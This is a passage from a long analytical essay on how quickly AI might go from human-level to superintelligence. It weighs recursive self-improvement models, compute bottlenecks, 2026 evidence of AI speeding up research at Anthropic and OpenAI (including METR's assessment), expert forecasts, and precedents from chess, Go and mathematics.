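Ord ranks the opening of new fields higher still. Probability theory gave people the words to ask about independence and variance, and nothing fundamental had prevented the ancients from inventing it. Somebody could have explained higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon with drawings in the sand, but it took two thousand years before anyone thought of them. Ord wrote in August 2026 that there was very little evidence of AI doing either kind of work, though he didn't claim that it can't. Nobody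 has a good benchmark for asking questions, so developers also have no good way to train the skill.

The example of Euclid can support either side. Many generations of capable people missed ideas within their reach, so adding more minds of the same kind doesn't produce new concepts quickly. But human-level minds did eventually find those ideas, and a group that thinks fast enough might not need two thousand calendar years.

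Patel replies that if AI can't yet ask powerful questions or open new fields, as Ord observes, then it solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel attributes such results to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different areas. Patel thinks these strengths are even more useful in AI research, where a method that works is valuable whether or not anyone has a theory of it. Patel grants that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, but Djbinder's later count does not support this. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

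Long proofs also require asking good questions on a small scale, because the prover has to guess which intermediate statements are worth proving. Proving and asking are therefore less distinct than Ord's essay suggests. Still, choosing a useful step towards a known goal is easier than choosing the goal, and people chose the goals for the results described here.

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a more fundamental limit, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts. Lerchner hypothesizes that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because this requires an agent that can use its own experience to connect symbols with physical reality. To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to what people knew before Newton.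 They think this model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

No seventeenth-century scholar could have done that alone either. It took people more than two centuries to invent the missing concepts one after another and test them by experiment. A fairer version would give the model's copies instruments and the equivalent of two centuries of work, and nobody knows how that would turn out. Its pace would depend in large part on the experiments, because faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions or biological processes.

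Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of AIs might reach superintelligence even if the barrier held each individual AI at human level. That is plausible for problems that existing concepts can solve, and the past year of mathematics shows that there were many of these. But a group whose members couldn't invent new concepts would fail, whatever its size, on a problem that the twenty thousand experts could solve only by inventing one.

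## Whether the extra labour speeds up AI research itself

Copies of a human-level AI could build a superintelligence without being one themselves. AI companies already employ people to build better models, and the copies could do that job faster, for longer hours and in much greater numbers.

Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips hands its research over to copies of its best model. The copies find a way to run the model with half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. The larger group then looks for the next improvement, which might be another saving or a cleverer model. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, calls this loop a "software intelligence explosion" because it needs no new chips or data centres. It would therefore be faster and harder to govern than a loop that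 depended on manufacturing more chips.

### When the loop accelerates

More labour doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software:

$$r = \frac{\text{doublings of software efficiency}}{\text{doublings of cumulative research effort}} > 1$$

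Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. To double efficiency once more, the company has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, but it now has twice as many copies to do the work. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
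|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 32 hours | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, partly because of new chips, so it takes three years to grow that much. When *r* is 0.7, the loop takes more than three years to complete the ten doublings and keeps slowing down. When *r* is 1.2, it completes them in about half a year.

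If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, efficiency would become infinite after a little over nine months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that friction in real systems usually slows such growth long before it nears infinity, which bends the curve into an S. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research, since its automation has only just begun.

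Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how far the loop would go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put *r* somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6 at the start, with a median of 1.2, and assumed that it would fall as software approached its limits. They guessed a 60% chance of more than three years of ordinary AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. These odds mostly reflect how little anyone knows, because the range for *r* includes both values at which progress would soon fizzle out and values at which it would explode.

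The limits of software are just as uncertain. One estimate of how much more efficient AI could become than a human brain relies on the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training. The rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate, with good reason, since the rule was fitted to ordinary language models, which are very far from a brain that small trained for that long.

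The common objection that ideas get harder to find rules out an explosion only if they get harder fast enough. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the industry needed 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over those four decades, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was around 5, which easily satisfies the condition for acceleration. For the American economy as a whole, their figures imply an *r* of only about a third.

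A more serious difficulty is that past research progress did not come from labour alone. Chip researchers got better computers and instruments each decade, and AI researchers got many more chips for experiments. Attributing all the progress to labour gives an estimate of *r* that will be too high for a company that suddenly gains a million researchers without any additional chips.

### What fast researchers have to wait for

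Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run on several processors, shows how much waiting matters. If a share *w* of a project is waiting and the rest runs *s* times as fast as before, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

If a tenth of the project's time is spent waiting, researchers who work ten times as fast finish the project 5.3 times as fast, and researchers who work a hundred times as fast finish it 9.2 times as fast. The gain stays below tenfold however fast they work, because the waiting time doesn't shrink.

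The final training run of a leading model usually takes three to four months, according to outside estimates mentioned in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong (gw, 2026). Suppose a company needs a year per model, with eight months of preparation and four of training. Researchers who worked ten times faster would cut the year to 4.8 months, and infinitely fast ones would cut it to four. The gain could never be more than threefold, and it would be smaller if some of the eight months of preparation were spent waiting for large experiments. New chip factories take even longer, at four to five years.

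Researchers can loosen these limits by shortening the waiting time, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. A method that trains the same model with a third of the calculation would cut a four-month run to about six weeks. Researchers can also prepare the next model while the current one trains, stop failing experiments early and try ideas on small models first. But a company in a race may prefer to use any savings to train a bigger model, in which case the run still takes four months.

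The deeper question is whether labour can take the place of experimental compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A high σ means that clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, while a σ near zero means that each is useless without more of the other. In a standard model where labour *L* and compute *C* matter equally at first, research output is

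$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of *L* and *C*. The table shows what happens when a company gets a thousand times as much labour and no extra compute.

| σ | Research output grows by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

The first row matches Amdahl's law with half the project spent waiting. So the predicted result is either a modest improvement or an explosion, depending on one disputed number that nobody can observe directly.

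Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute could replace each other easily. In a second version, which assumes that useful experiments must grow with the size of leading AI models, labour could hardly replace compute at all. Data on four companies over eleven years can't settle which version is right. That depends on whether researchers can learn enough about big models from experiments on small ones.

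In a thought experiment published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland ask readers to imagine a company with as much compute as a normal one but only a fifth as many researchers. These researchers also work 50 times slower, so each does about a week's thinking in a year. Most people would expect this company to make much slower progress. If so, they argue, researchers who are 50 times as fast and 50 times as numerous as normal should make much faster progress, unless today's companies happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops helping.

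This is a good answer to the claim that labour makes no difference, but it doesn't show that extra labour would help as much as a shortage would hurt. In the formula above, a shortage of labour reduces output at every σ, while a surplus helps much less when σ is low. With a σ of 0.5, a thousandth of the labour would leave about a five-hundredth of the output, while a thousand times the labour would only double it. This asymmetry requires only that companies already spend heavily on both inputs, so it doesn't depend on a coincidence.

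### Ideas that only work at scale

A related problem, raised on the Forethought podcast, is that some of the most valuable inventions in AI are useful only in large models. Its examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, which lets a model use only part of itself for each token. A company that went from 1,000 human researchers to a million copies on the same chips would have a thousandth as much experimental compute per researcher, and even less after setting aside the chips needed to run the copies. If it divided the compute evenly, each copy could test ideas only on tiny models, where an invention like the transformer might look no better than what it replaced.

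The company could divide its compute unevenly. Copies could test an idea at several small sizes, look at whether its advantage grows with size, and save the large experiments for the few ideas with the best trends. That takes judgement about which trends will continue, and a wrong choice could waste months.

Patel reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's claim that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Several groups had already noticed that attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate distant parts of a text, was useful. Patel thinks AI is well suited to finding such overlooked combinations. He may be right, but someone would still have had to train a large enough transformer in 2015 to find out that it was worth having.

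Some progress may need less invention than this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and public data from various years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling every year.

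Copies of an AI can choose, clean and rewrite text in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already improving its successors' training data. But Patel and Han's largest models used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, fifty million times less than Grok 4. If the best design ideas help only at scale, experiments this small will make them look less important than they are. Forethought also discusses whether a shortage of data could stop the feedback loop, and Davidson thinks it would not.

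### Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, all of this was theory. By 2026, companies were using enough AI in their own research to leave traces in their figures.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The company also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which Patel gives as more than 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that share of the work had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, research would have been 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because the work it leads may still take time and human help.

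At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The later figure is about nine times the $800 cost of an engineer working eight hours at $100 an hour. This spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that they are free to use them, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

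Companies' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work call for particular caution. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

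The public version of the August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

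The number two mattered because Anthropic had set thresholds for taking extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

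### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to slow down.

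Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

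METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

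| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index also becomes less reliable as models approach full marks on its tests, and they are close to full marks on several of Anthropic's.

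METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If it is right, AI's help alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it had been, or about 1.3 times using the lower estimate of 1.4 for the overall speedup. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Whether the result is surprising therefore depends partly on which estimate one accepts.

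METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the waiting problem, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information and took out a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

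Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. The evidence METR did see often had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers had seen "signs of life". As long as people have to do those parts, Amdahl's law applies to them as much as to a training run. More copies of the AI will speed up the rest of the work until the human work becomes the bottleneck.

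### Other explanations for the speedup

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for faster AI progress, one that doesn't depend on AI labour. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began large-scale training of models to reason through problems. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's pace didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Progress at the leading edge of the industry has become about twice as fast since the start of 2024. If reasoning training and AI labour had each doubled the pace, it would be about four times as fast.

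METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and the lower estimate it gets when it includes all developers fits this explanation. Its finding about training compute doesn't rule the explanation out, because a company can move compute from one kind of training to another without using more in total. However, METR's 80% refers to the situation a year later and relies on evidence that isn't public. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue in a straight line, as OpenAI's did after its own jump, whereas progress should keep getting faster if AI labour is the main cause.

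Larger models may also account for some of the speedup in the graph. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus models. The scores of its public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that METR also had scores for unreleased models, which continued to rise quickly, so a jump alone can't explain the graph. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump and a new trend, left out the smaller Sonnet models, and found a good fit with progress only 1.63 times as fast as before. AI's help would then explain less of the 1.9-fold speedup.

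METR also measured progress only on well-specified tasks. Naam's finding that time horizons are far longer on benchmarks than in companies' own work suggests discounting METR's results further, because a model could improve twice as fast on tests without becoming much more useful at work. And if Naam is right that extra agents help little with hard problems, and AI research consists mainly of such problems, extra copies would do little to speed it up.

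Patel answers that AI research is unusually close to a benchmark, because a company can tell from a score whether a new recipe trains a better model. A system that is good only at well-specified problems might therefore be much more useful for building AI than for most other jobs. This argument is convincing for the many small improvements that make up most algorithmic progress. It is less convincing for decisions about which large experiment to run, because each score is very expensive to obtain. METR's staff also found models poor at a comparable task, designing useful new evaluations.

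### OpenAI's pretraining record

Models eventually score near the maximum on benchmarks, and companies can train for them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Before a model learns to reason or use tools, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, and a perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki argues that most other methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

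*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Progress normally slows, because each further reduction in loss takes several times as much compute as the last.

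The bend is sharp largely because the line was so flat before it. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Models became far more capable between the two, mostly through later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

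Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the graph would make the newer models look worse than they were and leave out some of the progress made in 2024. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend but accepts that it could.

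Even if the bend is real, AI labour may not have caused it. In gw's account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. By then the company also had many more chips than it had been able to use well. It fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas together, and then trained larger models within a few months of one another. Human researchers could have done all of this at their usual pace.

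The numbers fit the backlog explanation reasonably well. Over the two trends combined, the loss fell by about 0.19 in the four years to November 2026, or a little under 0.05 a year. If the backlog explains the bend, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either the flat part or the steep one, and it is only about twice the rate of the earlier period. The explanation also fits Pachocki's forecast that AI will bring its burst of pretraining discoveries in 2027 at the earliest, which would be odd if the burst had already happened.

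Capability indices don't show a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. For instance, a model with a better grasp of text might already answer well with little reasoning but gain less from reasoning for longer. METR gave the note proposing this hypothesis less review than its usual research.

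OpenAI's researchers have been using several times as many agents every few months. If that labour were already speeding up research a great deal, one would expect the company's capability scores to have bent upward by now, but they show no such break. The effect may be delayed, since ideas found in the summer of 2026 can't affect any model's score until the next large training run. Further points on the pretraining graph will help to distinguish the explanations. On gw's account, the loss should soon return to a slower decline as the backlog runs out, while growing AI labour would keep it falling quickly.

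## How long the step is expected to take

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey of experts that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The experts were asked to assume that a machine would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how soon after that some machine would greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, but there were large differences between the groups of experts surveyed.

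| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The overall figure of 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups because the group in the first row sent 42% of the replies. Most of these respondents were committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of human-level AI.

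Newer surveys tend to ask when human-level AI will arrive, not how long the step from there to superintelligence will take. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) cites two of them. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors gave even odds by 2047, and a later panel of 205 experts had a median of 2050. The answers depend heavily on wording. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the 2023 respondents said 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that met the first condition would nearly meet the second, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people react to the question. In December 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold gave an earlier date, with even odds of AGI by 2030, but it did not cover the step to superintelligence either.

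### A simulated AI company

The AI Futures Project estimates the interval by simulating a leading AI company many times under different assumptions. The simulation follows two skills: coding, which lets the company carry out experiments faster, and "research taste", which lets it choose better experiments and learn more from them. The company passes four main milestones:

1. An automated coder can replace the company's whole coding staff.
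2. A superhuman AI researcher has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all the human researchers unnecessary.
3. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. A superintelligence is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two.

None of these marks the arrival of human-level AI. An automated coder might come earlier, because it could still lack skills that most people have. Part of the interval that the model measures would then pass before the first human-level AI existed.

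Once AI does all the coding, more coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress then depends mostly on research taste, the ability to get more out of each experiment. Three numbers determine whether better taste alone can keep progress accelerating. The first is how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, which Lifland puts at about four times. The others are how quickly an AI's taste improves as effective compute grows and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

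With Lifland's median values, taste alone is not enough to make the research speedup double faster each time, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. In the other runs, the company can still reach superintelligence because its supply of computing power can also grow in the model.

With these settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Using his own judgement, Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

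In August 2026, the group added the time needed to retrain a model with each new method, a delay it had overlooked. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that this made very fast transitions less likely. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for unforeseen delays by giving a 25% chance that the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes at least six months, whatever the simulation produces.

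### Forecasts that moved within months

The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. By December, its improved model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the one-year transition to about eighteen months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newly tested models had done so well.

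The biggest change in forecasts followed METR's study of Anthropic, which implied that AI's help alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, there was less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, so they must think the second milestone is quite likely to follow the first within months.

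Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup moves their model's median date for the researcher to February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a lower estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff, so they don't confirm each other independently and would be wrong together if those sources were wrong.

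Patel once expected superintelligence to take most of a decade but now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower standard than outperforming large groups of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default.

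Some forecasts depend on one weakly supported number. In an earlier version of the AI Futures Model, the predicted arrival of the automated coder depended on how quickly time horizons grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The model's developers have since given more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

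### From five months to seventy-two years

Burtsev uses a much simpler model to show how the interval depends on feedback. Capability, *x*, runs from 0 today to 1, the most that current methods can achieve. It grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,(1-x)^2\,e^{\Phi}$$

where *r* is the basic pace of research and (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> makes progress harder near the limit. The last term is the help that AI gives to AI research. It depends on how capable AI was half a year earlier, because improvements take time to reach the next model. Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and chooses *r* so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with the surveys.

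| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the step from human-level AI to superintelligence far more than it shortens the wait for human-level AI, because its effects build up as AI improves. Burtsev presents these scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured how strong the feedback is.

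The positions of the two thresholds are just as uncertain, and they matter a great deal. Without feedback, the time to reach a capability *x* is

$$t = \frac{x}{r(1-x)}$$

Without feedback from self-improvement, lowering the superintelligence threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would shorten the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to 32. At 0.9, it would be 192 years. Burtsev's thresholds also make this interval three times as long as the wait for human-level AI, whatever the pace of research. If human-level AI were two years away instead of 24, superintelligence would follow six years later, even without self-improvement.

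### Speed and copies without self-improvement

Burtsev's model can isolate the effect of extra labour if we raise *r* when human-level AI arrives and leave out feedback. Suppose 1.2 million copies replace 1,000 researchers, as in the estimate for Grok 4's cluster. If a thousand times as many workers do about 35 times as much research, roughly as Ord's lower value of λ implies, the interval shrinks from 72 years to about two. But if a shortage of experiments holds up research, and the extra labour only doubles its output, the interval is still 36 years. Copies could therefore make the interval short without feedback, but only if they can make progress without a matching increase in experiments.

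The AI Futures Model is closer to the pessimistic case. In its later stages, extra labour adds little, and a short interval depends mostly on AI getting better at choosing experiments.

The two models also differ in their hardware assumptions. In one set of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing as human-level AI, while available effective compute grows by only about 28% a year. A hundredfold increase would take 18 years at that rate, but two years at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Burtsev therefore assumes a much tighter hardware limit than recent trends suggest, although growth could slow.

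*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an older forecast, uses a much earlier starting point. It measures the time from when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research to when it can do all of them. The table lists this forecast alongside the others.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2012–13 | Typical person's level in most professions | Far above every person in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
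| Compute-centric framework | AI can do 20% of AI research | AI can do all of it | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's adjustments, December 2025 | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Burtsev's scenarios | Halfway to the limit of current methods | 80% of the way | Five months to 72 years |

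The compute-centric forecast ends when AI could take over all of AI research, so it mostly covers the time before the intervals in the other rows. Adding or averaging the rows would give a meaningless number.

### Chess, Go and competition mathematics

AI has already gone from amateur to superhuman in some narrower skills. In chess, the program Mac Hack beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a casual player, in 1967. Bell Labs' Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess computers therefore took 30 years to get from casual player to world champion, including 14 years from master level.

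Progress was faster in Go. In 2012, the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya, but only with a head start of four stones. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The next year, a successor that had learned only by playing against itself beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

AI improved even faster at mathematics. Patel recalls that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, two years before their gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The jump was a little less sudden than this suggests, since a specialised DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, though it needed up to three days for some problems. Several students outscored the models in 2025, but a year later AI was solving famous open problems. It had gone from a good student's level to well past the best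 contestants in about two years.

| Skill | Strong amateur or student | Beyond the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1983 | 1997 | 14 |
| Go | 2012 | 2016–17 | 4 to 5 |
| Competition mathematics | 2024 | 2025–26 | 1 to 2 |

AISafety.info uses chess and Go to argue that human intelligence may cover only a small part of the possible range, in which case AI would soon pass through it. The AI Futures Model also uses these precedents. It estimates how quickly AI's research taste will improve based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills.

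General ability could take longer for several reasons. The rules of a game are easy to simulate, so a program can play millions of practice games, and a computer can check a proof. A model learning to run a company or design a vaccine gets far less practice and much slower feedback. Superintelligence also requires nearly every skill, so its arrival depends on the skills that take longest to develop. The three examples are also not a random sample, because people remember the contests that machines won.

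Some differences from chess and Go suggest that the step could be faster for general AI. A model that is good at research can help build its successor, which a chess program can't do. General models also now improve at many skills together, while chess and Go needed separate, specialised systems.

### Reasons to expect a long interval

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganize around it. They expect AI's effects to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

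This is a good argument about how soon AI will change the economy, but it is less relevant to the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which ends once a superintelligence exists, even if people haven't yet put it to use. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours and did not depend on any other company adopting AI.

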